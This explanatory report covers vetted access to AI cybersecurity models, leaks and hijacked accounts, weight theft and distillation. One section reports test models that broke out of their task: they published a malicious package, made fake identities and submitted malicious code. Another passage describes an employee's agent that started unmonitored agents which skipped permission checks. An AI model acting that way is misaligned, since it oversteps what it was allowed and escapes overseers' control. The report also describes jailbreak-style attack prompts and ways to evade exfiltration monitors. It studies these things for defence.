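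A customer approved for one of these programs still needs permission to attack a particular system. That permission covers one job and can end with the contract, while approval for the program continues. Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that somebody authorises each test, but its evidence list for commercial testing firms does not include that confirmation, even though those firms test other people's systems. The application for a managed service includes questions about who runs the model and what clients receive, but it does not require any confirmation from the clients.

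OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. Its later rules are strongest on who is using the model. For example, GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from an agreed list of internet addresses, but this does not limit which systems the model attacks. Anthropic requires outbound network controls, which a firm could use to block everything outside the agreed targets, but the firm sets them up itself.

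A developer could ask each client to approve a test directly. That would catch a tester who invents a contract, and might catch an outdated address, but many clients would object to the developer learning which companies are looking for weaknesses and when. For now, developers mostly rely on the customer's word that it has authority to test the target, and on noticing afterwards that something looks wrong.

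### Refusals and waiting times

When OpenAI introduced the two tiers, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still interrupt approved users' permitted work in every tier, and OpenAI gives a similar warning even for Red.

The developers reply that most defenders need no special access, and that those who do can get the lower tier quickly. A two-day wait is reasonable for a planned project but long for a company that has just found an intruder on its network. Such a company would have to apply before it has a problem, and companies without a security team are the least likely to think of that. The delay is more serious for penetration testers. Anthropic admits that demand has pushed reviews beyond two weeks, and a firm like Larkfield then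 needs a second approval.

### Small and foreign defenders

O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetted access protects companies that can afford the compliance work, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software in those companies' products have no budget for it. In O'Shei's view, identity checks buy time, but the maintainers still have to deal with all the flaws that other people's tools find.

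That is a fair description of GPT-6 Cyber, which individuals cannot apply for, but it is less true of the lower tiers. Anthropic lets open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, among others, apply for Defense Access with little more than an ID and a description of their work. Both companies also offer funding or credits. OpenAI set aside $10 million in credits for security teams in April, and in August Anthropic announced a fund of $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects.

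The harder part of O'Shei's objection concerns maintainers' time. A maintainer who receives two hundred accurate reports from companies with better models still has to write, test and release the repairs, often in the evening after another job. AI credits help with some of this work, and Anthropic's fund covers patching. But a maintainer may need someone to share the work more than access to another model.

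Defenders outside the United States face a different obstacle. Anthropic's eleven launch partners were all headquartered in the US, as were the banks, security firms and other companies that OpenAI named as early participants in April. The published rules are more open. Anthropic accepts passports and national identity cards from individuals, and it recognizes both American accreditations and CHECK, a British government scheme.

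Nationality may matter more at the highest level of access. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access must go through a review that involves the US government, and may have to tell that government how the grid could be attacked. The operator might reasonably prefer to go without access. Defenders in regions where Anthropic does not offer Claude cannot get access at all, however good their evidence.

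### Private companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI decide which security firms may use some of the most capable tools in their field. A rejected firm can apply to Anthropic again after a week, but Anthropic's guide to the program mentions no appeal to anyone outside the company. These decisions can affect competition. Glasswing's partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, while their rivals outside the program had to work without Mythos Preview. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell code-scanning tools, so some applicants may be their competitors.

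A practical argument for letting developers choose the customers, as they do now, is that a developer runs the model, sees how customers use it and can shut off an account immediately, which an outside body could not do without the developer's help. Governments could choose instead, but many of them also carry out cyber attacks and would have their own reasons to favour some applicants.

Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually be the best place for large security projects of this kind. Six months later it brought the US government into the reviews for its highest tier but kept control of the other decisions. An outside body could hear appeals and publish figures on who gets rejected without running the models. This would be a smaller change than the one Anthropic proposed and would address much of the objection.

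### The dispute over Daybreak Blue data

In late October 2026, OpenAI emailed some Daybreak Blue users that from November 29 it would train its models on their sessions. KIberblick's *OpenAI trainiert mit Daybreak-Blue-Sitzungen* (2026) explains why this angered security researchers. Daybreak requires a form of account protection that automatically switches off the setting that lets OpenAI train on a user's conversations. OpenAI now planned to train on Blue sessions even with that setting off, and said it would do so to improve its safeguards against cyber misuse.

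Researchers often use these sessions to examine unpatched flaws, and many have promised a client to keep the flaws secret, so they cannot hand over the details as training data. Storing sessions to look for misuse already exposes secrets to some people at the developer, but the developer can delete the stored sessions later. Removing information from a trained model is much harder, and models sometimes repeat parts of what they learned. The risk would be smaller if OpenAI used the sessions only to train separate filters, which do not write answers for users.

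The change exempted business and enterprise customers, so the burden fell on independent researchers with personal accounts, who already get less from the program. KIberblick advises teams that use Daybreak at work to move to a business account, but that doesn't help a hobbyist who looks for flaws in free software.

After the protests, OpenAI sent a second email, according to KIberblick, which cites a report by the news site Runtime Wire. In it, OpenAI promised personal users a way to keep their Daybreak sessions out of training, though it may still use sessions flagged in a safety check for safety purposes. As of November 1, the company had not explained how the opt-out would work. KIberblick recommended keeping passwords, internal system details and unpublished flaws from clients' projects out of the sessions until OpenAI explained it.

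## Misuse through approved or hijacked access

Identity checks protect a model only while the person using an approved account is the person the developer approved. Criminals have repeatedly used other people's accounts to access Anthropic's ordinary models. In April 2026, outsiders also gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. There is no sign that any of these people copied a model, so Anthropic or its customers could still cut off their access.

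### Mythos Preview on launch day

On April 7, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a few members of a private Discord channel for gathering information about unreleased AI models began using Mythos Preview. Bloomberg first reported this two weeks later, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* summarizes its findings. The users guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic uses for its other models, and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration as proof.

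Guessing a restricted model's address should not be enough to open it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, reported that the group was helped by one member's job at an Anthropic contractor and by what it had learned about Anthropic's past practices from data that hackers took from Mercor, a startup that helps train AI. Presumably the group found the model by guessing its address and opened it with the contractor's access, but the exact sequence is unclear.

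The group described its motive as curiosity. According to Bloomberg, its members used the model regularly but not for cyberattacks. The AI Track's *Anthropic Investigates Unauthorized Access to Claude Mythos Preview* reports that they held back partly to avoid detection. A person connected with the group also told Bloomberg that the group had access to other unreleased models.

Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its core systems. The group could still use the model when Bloomberg published its story. When Jungco wrote *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, the investigation was continuing and the vendor's identity was unclear. Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome, so it is unclear when and how the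 access ended.

Some later rules would make a repeat harder. Anthropic now requires company devices and a limited list of users in its higher tiers, which makes it harder for an employee to share access with friends. OpenAI's list of approved internet addresses for GPT-6 Cyber would stop a stranger who had only worked out where the model was. But these rules apply to customers, and the April group got in through an Anthropic contractor. The rules would have helped only if Anthropic had held its own suppliers to similar standards.

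### Stolen keys and hijacked endpoints

Most people who hijack AI access want free computing and an account in someone else's name. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of internet addresses. Most came from people looking for usable models, trying stolen keys or searching for exposed settings files.

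One group had built an attack agent and sent its complete instructions to the decoy, expecting a real model to carry them out. The agent was meant to find targets, break in, steal data and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. If the decoy had been a company's real endpoint (the address where a model accepts requests), the company would have paid for the attacks, and the provider might have banned it instead of the attackers.

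The instructions included a long passage meant to persuade a commercial model not to refuse, which the group might not have needed with a hijacked GPT-5.6-Cyber account.

In its September report on misuse, Anthropic describes a trade in stolen access. Thieves collect keys that companies accidentally left in apps, public code and chatbots, and often sell them through brokers to unofficial resellers of Claude. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access but secretly supplied a different model and used its software to steal customers' Anthropic logins.

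Some criminals seek out restricted models. A Russian-speaking extortionist who had previously attacked hotel-booking companies tricked one AI vendor's automated testing system into revealing its keys, then used similar techniques to attack about 30 AI companies in four days. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and Anthropic reports that its own systems remained secure. Anthropic has also seen groups try to reach restricted models through vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programs, so contractors like the one in the April incident are now deliberate targets.

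### What attackers achieve with ordinary models

The cyber cases in Anthropic's report date from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involves a permissive variant, yet several attackers did work that would once have taken a team.

One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, and got into at least 14. The activist used stolen keys for the month-long campaign, and the requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. The activist developed an exploit with Claude for a previously undocumented flaw and used it to compromise at least four websites. The activist also breached a campaign-management platform and obtained about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, and built a service that let anyone search by name for people affiliated with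 a political movement.

Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, they used AI agents to do nearly all the work of collecting login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours.

In a third operation, AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it went undetected. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Anthropic's evidence is consistent with public reports linking the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group associated with the Russian state. Defenders used to slow such groups down by writing new detection rules, but each rule delays an attacker much less if the attacker can automatically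 rebuild its tools.

In the case closest to a security specialist's work, Chinese-speaking operators, two of them computer science undergraduates, had Claude search security products and network equipment for unknown flaws around the clock. One of their automated processes produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, and the group confirmed several flaws in a major security product in its own lab. The work included searching compiled binaries. Anthropic's filters are supposed to block this on Opus 5, but Anthropic does not say which Claude versions the operators used for it.

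These are Anthropic's most notable cases rather than a typical sample. Anthropic also cannot rerun the attacks without AI to measure how much the AI contributed. People still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data, and most of the break-ins relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched machines.

A permissive specialist would therefore have helped some of these attackers much more than others. The students spent much of their effort on finding flaws and building exploits, the tasks for which OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber. The ShinyHunters affiliates often had a working password or key already and needed help sorting data and navigating unfamiliar systems, which a general model can provide. Anthropic separately analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now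 stand out for how well they organise AI into a working operation rather than for their technical skill. A specialist model does not do that organising for them.

### Approved users with bad intentions

There appears to be no public case of an approved cyber defender misusing a specialist model. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. The report deals only with Claude, so it doesn't rule out misuse of OpenAI's specialist models.

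It is also too early to take much comfort from this. OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, and Anthropic opened its three tiers in October, after the period the report covers. Anthropic's finding also covers only malicious activity, not all unauthorised use. The Discord group used a Mythos model for two weeks without permission, but apparently not to attack anyone.

Two people in Anthropic's cases had backgrounds that could look respectable on an application for trusted access. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have earned bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the companies the affiliate had broken into and extorted. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive role at another. Anthropic does not report that either person applied, and it does not offer Claude in China.

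If a tester at an approved firm added a former employer's website to the target list for a client's test, a colleague who checked the list against the contract would notice it. A two-person firm may have nobody to do that check.

### The Binance theft

An intruder can also use the AI tools that a company has set up for its own staff. On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed a North Korean hacking group called TraderTraitor, and North Korea denied it. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, gives the sequence from Binance's incident report:

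- In June, an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues.
- In September, the attackers posed as an employer and contacted another engineer, who was looking for a new job. After several interviews they gave him a coding test that contained malware.
- On October 20, they used the compromised computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems used by two wallet developers.
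- On October 29, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises transfers from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and then they moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

According to Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the only novelty in the theft was that the victim had AI, and none of the other steps required a model. His view helps correct descriptions of the theft as an AI attack. An internal AI tool could be anything from a coding assistant to a system that manages employees' computers, so the case shows little about how much damage a defensive AI specialist would do in the same position.

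A specialist model could be more useful to an intruder if it had access to the company's source code, test credentials and list of unrepaired flaws. The harm would depend largely on what the company let the model do. An intruder can do less with a model that can only suggest code changes than with one that can install software on other people's machines.

Switching off the AI tool on October 21 would probably not have prevented the theft, because the attackers already controlled the developers' systems. Binance has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials, according to *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026). By November 3, about $2.85 billion of the stolen money had been frozen or intercepted.

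### Models that exceeded their task

A specialist can also do harm without being stolen. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and Anthropic then searched its own tests for similar behaviour. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) describes three cases, including one in which a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in a separate AISI test in July, Mythos 5 created fake identities and submitted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to weak operational security and the models' willingness to cause harm to complete a narrow task. All the Claude models in these incidents ran without their cyber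 safeguards so that testers could measure their abilities.

### How wide access adds up

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview through the companies in the program. He thought this made a leak almost inevitable. When many organisations have access, a small risk of a leak at each one can add up to a large overall risk.

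Suppose that 200 organisations have access to a model and that each has an illustrative 0.1% chance of a leak in any month, independently of the others. A single organisation would then leak about once in 83 years. But together, the 200 organisations have 200 × 12 = 2,400 monthly chances to leak in a year. The probability of no leak in that year is 0.999^2400, or about 9%, so the probability of at least one is about 91%.

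The same calculation gives these chances of at least one leak in a year for other numbers:

| Organisations with access | 0.1% monthly risk each | 0.01% monthly risk each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 6% |
| 200 | 91% | 21% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 70% |

In this example, making each of the 200 organisations ten times safer lowers the risk more than removing 150 of them. This favours strict security conditions over a very short customer list, provided the conditions make organisations that much safer.

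Real leaks are not independent, because many customers may use the same contractor, cloud service or login system, and one break-in can expose them together. In the extreme case, any leak exposes all 200 organisations, but the chance of a leak in a year is only about 1.2%.

Testing has already produced a cluster of this kind. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that one outside partner had built all four of the evaluations in which Anthropic's models reached the open internet. Attackers also reuse a method that has worked, as the extortionist who attacked 30 AI companies did, so a leak at one company can be a sign of higher risk at the others over the following days.

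A careless firm is also more likely than average to leak in any given month, and a firm that has just suffered a leak may tighten its security. The 91% is best read as a warning that a developer with many customers cannot expect to prevent every leak and should plan for some.

### Cutting off access

The damage from a leak depends partly on how long it lasts. The example with 200 organisations produces an average of 2.4 leaks a year. If each lasts three weeks, attackers get about 50 days of access a year, but if the developer closes each within a day, they get less than three.

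The known cases lasted much too long by this standard. The Discord group had access to Mythos Preview for at least two weeks, a ShinyHunters affiliate used one stolen key for about three, and the French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month. GPT-6.2 Astra took little more than five hours in its fastest takeover of AISI's hardened practice network. Closing a hijacked account after two weeks can protect later victims but is too late to protect the first.

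Monitoring could shorten this time if the developer notices a change in how an account is used, for example when a hospital's security team starts scanning foreign government websites. The same change would be less suspicious at a testing firm, which often takes on new clients. Anthropic used what it learned from the 832 banned accounts to update its detection of high-risk users, but thieves can try to blend in, as the activist did.

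Stored transcripts help a developer find misuse it missed at the time. Anthropic reported three incidents in July in which its models reached real systems during tests. In *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, Muncaster (2026) reported a fourth in September. According to Stan, Anthropic identified the four by scanning about 481 million transcripts. After a customer reports a stolen key, the developer could run a similar search to learn what the thief asked for and which organisations to warn.

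A developer cannot run such a search if it has promised not to keep the customer's data. Anthropic has tried to reduce this conflict between privacy and security with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*). The monitoring can catch some misuse as it happens, but if it misses an attack, the developer has no stored conversation to examine later.

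After the developer closes a hijacked account, the attacker keeps any exploits, passwords and data already obtained, and the legitimate customer may also lose access to the model, possibly while dealing with the break-in. Keys that expire automatically can end the attacker's access sooner. Under the seven-day limit in Anthropic's lowest tier, a key copied once could not have worked for three weeks. Expiry does not help if the attacker still controls the customer's computer. Anthropic found malware that kept collecting new login sessions after victims had reset the old ones, so the customer has to clean the computer before replacing the key.

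## Theft of the model itself

A developer can close a hijacked account, but it cannot shut down a stolen copy of the weights on somebody else's computers. There appears to be no public case of anyone stealing a closed security specialist's weights. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview in April only sent it requests. Anthropic's August risk report seems to describe the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

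Other models have leaked completely. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites a Meta model that spread online in 2023 and, as a less clear case, a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both apparently leaked through people who had received a copy with the developer's permission. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not give customers copies of their strongest models, so a thief would have to take one from the developer or from a company that runs the model on the developer's behalf.

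### What a developer loses with the weights

OpenAI runs the filters and monitors for GPT-6 Cyber on its own servers, where it also checks the customer's account and internet address. None of these safeguards apply to a stolen copy running elsewhere. OpenAI would also have no record of the thief's requests, so it could not use them to identify which organisations to warn.

The thief could also retrain the copy. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working on stronger protection for weights, warned in *Security* that thieves can undo a model's safety training. The altered DeepSeek model at Prime Intellect suggests that this need not make a model much less capable. OpenAI does not let customers fine-tune its specialist model, but a thief could train it further to attack whatever equipment they chose.

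Anthropic describes the restricted Mythos 5 and the public Fable 5 as two configurations of one Claude model, so anyone who copied the weights behind the public service would also have Mythos 5. Vetting the users of Mythos 5 makes misuse through accounts less likely but does not protect against this kind of theft.

### What a thief still needs

RAND names two things a thief needs besides the weights. One is the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together. The architecture is much harder to keep secret than the weights because it is small and many engineers have to know it. A thief might also work it out from the weights.

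The other is computing hardware. Developers do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, but a model with a trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), each stored in one byte, would take up a terabyte. An Nvidia H200, a chip made for running AI models, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 gigabytes, just enough for the model and some working data. Such servers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, but cloud companies rent them by the hour. Retraining the model or running hundreds of agents at once takes considerably more hardware.

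The thief also needs software that lets the model run commands, read the results and keep track of a long task. Good agent software can greatly improve a model's results, as BountyBench and Microsoft's combined system showed. The thief could start with free tools but would lack whatever the developer had built around its own model.

These costs make weight theft unattractive to most people who steal AI access today, because they want free computing and would have to pay for their own to run a stolen model. A government or a rich criminal group has more reason to try. It may already have the hardware, and with a private copy it could work for months without a developer monitoring it.

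### Fewer people and machines with access

RAND's first recommendation is to keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, because one forgotten copy can make all the other protections pointless. In May 2025, Thiergart said researchers at some companies still kept weights on their own laptops.

The 32 experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some thought the weights could be secure only if at most a few dozen people had access, while others considered this limit unnecessary or impractical. A developer can avoid part of this dispute by letting researchers run experiments through software that doesn't let them copy the weights. Anthropic requires a second person to approve access, which stops a dishonest employee from acting alone.

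AI agents are now among those with access. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's document, describes an employee's agent that worked on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks and were not monitored. Anthropic noticed them only because one deleted many other jobs. The incident involved no theft, but an agent that copied a file instead of deleting jobs might have gone unnoticed.

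### Encryption

If weights are encrypted in storage, someone who steals the disk can't use them without the key. Encryption suits checkpoints particularly well. These are copies saved during training, and they need protection because later ones can be nearly as good as the finished model, but the developer rarely needs to open them. OpenAI introduced checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was the first model the company rated Critical, its highest level, in cybersecurity.

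Encryption makes it harder to steal a stored model, but a model in use is harder to protect this way. The server has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, so an intruder who controls the server may be able to read them from its memory.

### Limits on outgoing data

Copying a one-terabyte model at 100 megabytes per second takes a little under three hours, so a thief could finish in one evening after the security team has gone home. If the developer limits outbound data to one gigabyte a day, the same copy takes 1,000 days, and the model would be badly out of date before the thief had all of it.

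Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind in May 2025. It expects to eventually set them so low that even an intruder deep inside its systems would find it very hard to take the weights before somebody noticed. RAND's experts argued heatedly about the idea. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would fail and seriously hamper legitimate work.

Both sides may be right about different machines. A computer that only stores weights needs to send out little data, so a developer can strictly limit its outbound traffic. A server that answers customers has to send out text all day, and an intruder who controls it could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider a service that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day. At that rate, an intruder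 could extract a one-terabyte model in about a day.

Their defence is to have a second, trusted server repeat the model's work and compare the answers. Hiding data in the answers changes them, so an intruder must hide very little or risk detection. In tests on an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited hidden data to less than 0.5% of the traffic. At that rate, stealing the one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of one.

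The comparison is difficult because tiny rounding differences can lead two honest servers to produce different words for the same request. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports at least one such mismatch in 41% to 87% of harmless answers, depending on the model. The paper's detector therefore adds up weak evidence over many answers instead of reacting to each mismatch. It caught an attacker with limited knowledge of the server in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm.

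An attacker who knew more about the server did better. On two of the four models, the detector almost never caught this attacker within 250 answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such slow leaks may be useless for stealing a whole model but can still carry small secrets. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that the company has since built a prototype that checks some of its real traffic. So far the wider project has caught one rare and harmless fault.

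### Protected hardware and separate networks

Confidential computing aims to protect a model's weights while the model is running, which ordinary encryption does not do. The processor keeps the weights encrypted in memory and decrypts them only inside a protected area, which even the server's administrator cannot read. The developer can withhold the key until the server proves that it is running approved software. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, although in mid-2024 the technology was not yet ready for production use.

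RAND also recommends enforcing the limits on outgoing data in hardware. An intruder with administrator rights can change a rate limit set in software, but would have to get into the building to change one built into the hardware.

The strictest measure is to keep the weights on a network with no outside connection. This can work for storage and perhaps for research, but customers need access to the models they use. Thiergart asked whether a developer could still serve customers under the highest level of protection. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of isolated working environments, mainly to measure how much they slowed its staff, and it planned to run some of its models in isolation soon.

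### RAND's five levels

RAND grouped these measures into five security levels, which have become the common scale in this field. Each level describes the attackers a system at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic precautions |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Few, monitored copies of the weights; regular outside testing |
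| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest employees | Software that restricts copying; two independent layers of protection |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Confidential computing; output limits in hardware; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | Complete isolation of stored weights; eight layers |

The upper levels are less certain than the table suggests. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop everyone, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state.

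Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing RAND's SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps adopting some SL4 measures and others well behind. A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. Both estimates come from outsiders, and companies publish too little for anyone to check them properly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, lists access control, monitoring, hardened systems and limits on outgoing data, but does not claim a RAND level.

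Anthropic's August risk report says its protections are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of zero-days, and that no leading developer meets the standard of protecting against them. The report lists ten protections for the weights, but the public version redacts the caveats on six of them. Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*), which is more than the company claims to have achieved.

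A developer's security level can also fall while its defenses stay the same, because the levels depend on what attackers can do. A criminal gang with a model that finds zero-days may be able to attack like a state group, so measures that would have stopped the gang in 2024 may no longer be enough.

SL5 is still some years away. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 controls and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead. Until then, a government determined to steal a specialist security model's weights has a realistic chance of succeeding, and protections mostly make the theft slow, expensive and likely to attract attention.

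### When the specialist is a small file

A thief might be able to steal a specialist model without copying a terabyte of data. Fine-tuning often changes a model in a fairly simple way, and engineers can store the change as a low-rank difference, separate from the general model.

Most of a model's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns contains 67,108,864 numbers, and a full record of how fine-tuning changed it would contain just as many. A low-rank difference approximates the change as the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, one is 8,192 by 16 and the other is 16 by 8,192. Together they contain 2 × 8,192 × 16 = 262,144 numbers, 256 times fewer than the full record.

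If the same saving applied to the whole trillion-parameter model, the specialist's tuning would fit into about 3.9 gigabytes:

| Outgoing data | Whole model, 1 terabyte | Tuning only, 3.9 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabytes per second | 2 hours 47 minutes | 39 seconds |
| 5 gigabytes per day | 200 days | 19 hours |
| 1 gigabyte per day | 1,000 days | 4 days |

The middle row is the capacity left in Rinberg and colleagues' example after the checks on answers. A limit that makes stealing a whole model hopeless may still let an intruder steal the tuning in less than a day. But the example assumes a very busy service. A specialist with a few hundred customers sends much less text, so an intruder has less room to hide stolen data in it.

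The small file is useless by itself because it only describes changes to one general model. Someone who stole the tuning for GPT-6 Cyber would also need the weights of GPT-6 Astra. The danger is greater if the thief already has the general model, or if the developer built the specialist on an open-weight model that anyone can download.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish how they store their specialists. OpenAI may well have trained GPT-6 Cyber so extensively that a tuning file with a rank of 16 could not capture the changes. A higher rank would make the file larger, and a specialist stored as a complete model would take as long to steal as the general one. If a developer uses small tuning files, it should control who can open them as strictly as it controls access to passwords, because data transfer limits designed to stop the theft of terabytes will not stop the theft of files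 this small.

### Should specialists get stronger protection?

*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that developers should protect some models better than their leading public model, starting with those they use internally. It would extend this extra protection to permissive variants such as GPT-5.5-Cyber and to versions with no safeguards. The essay proposes a minimum of roughly SL4 for all these models, which would let developers try out stricter security before extending it to the whole company.

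OpenAI has not said publicly whether it does this. The additional protections for Astra also cover "similar models", which presumably include GPT-6 Cyber because it was made from Astra and has the same Critical rating. The GPT-5.6 safety report mentions special controls for "high-risk" weights, but it came out a month before GPT-5.6-Cyber and does not discuss that model.

A specialist model is in one respect easier to protect than a general one, because it has few customers and OpenAI can run it on few machines, with delays that would annoy the public. The general model has to be on enough servers for millions of users, which makes it easier to steal, and a thief who could retrain it would probably prefer to take it instead. Stronger protection for specialists is therefore less worthwhile if it takes staff away from protecting the general model. Anthropic cannot protect the two separately,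 because its restricted and public models share their weights.

### Several clouds, several places to steal from

Large AI developers run their models in many data centres, often with several cloud companies. Each host has its own staff and suppliers and makes its own mistakes, and a thief needs to copy the model from only one of them. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its new computing capacity comes from providers whose security is uneven, and that this gives attackers more places to try.

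The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic's promise of strong protection against corporate espionage must cover espionage by Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies compete with Anthropic in AI while also supplying it with computing power or selling its models. Someone who controls the machines might reach the weights without breaking in from outside. Anthropic's policy treated sophisticated insiders as out of scope, so whether it covered this threat depends on whether a cloud company's staff count as outsiders or insiders.

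Confidential computing would help, since it is designed to keep a machine's owner from reading what runs on it. The large cloud companies also have long experience defending against states, which a young AI company would have to gain quickly if it moved everything into its own buildings. Anthropic is building its own data centres, and in October it added their physical security to its goals for July 2027.

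### Distillation, or theft without a break-in

Developers routinely use distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. The dispute is about using it on another company's model in violation of that company's terms.

On September 10, 2026, Anthropic accused seven laboratories in China of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax among them. The laboratories usually reached Claude through resellers, which opened thousands of accounts with invented identities, stolen cards or stolen keys. Some bought records of other people's conversations with Claude. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot also fed Claude conversations between their own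 models and users, some containing sensitive information from large companies and government-linked bodies.

In the largest campaign, Anthropic counted 151 million exchanges between May and July and attributed them to operators linked to Alibaba. CyberScoop reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or around 850 per account, more than a person could plausibly type.

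Two days before Anthropic's accusation, three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of the same practice, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, Reuters reported in November. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has a commercial interest in the claim that distillation was the main reason. It can tell from its traffic records that somebody collected its models' answers, but not how much those answers contributed to a rival's model.

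Anthropic also argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the source model's safeguards. Anthropic's filters do not transfer, but a laboratory can train its own model to refuse. The original DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused most of the harmful requests in Prime Intellect's tests, whether or not it had learned anything from Claude. But those refusals gave little lasting protection because anyone could alter the published weights.

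### Can a specialist's skill be distilled?

The September accusations concern general abilities such as coding, reasoning and tool use. For security skills, the best evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own defences. The company trained models on real Claude conversations and measured how much they improved at coding, cyberattacks and biology. It then repeated the test with two defences in place. One shows users only a summary of Claude's reasoning, and the other uses a smaller model to shorten the remarks Claude writes between its actions.

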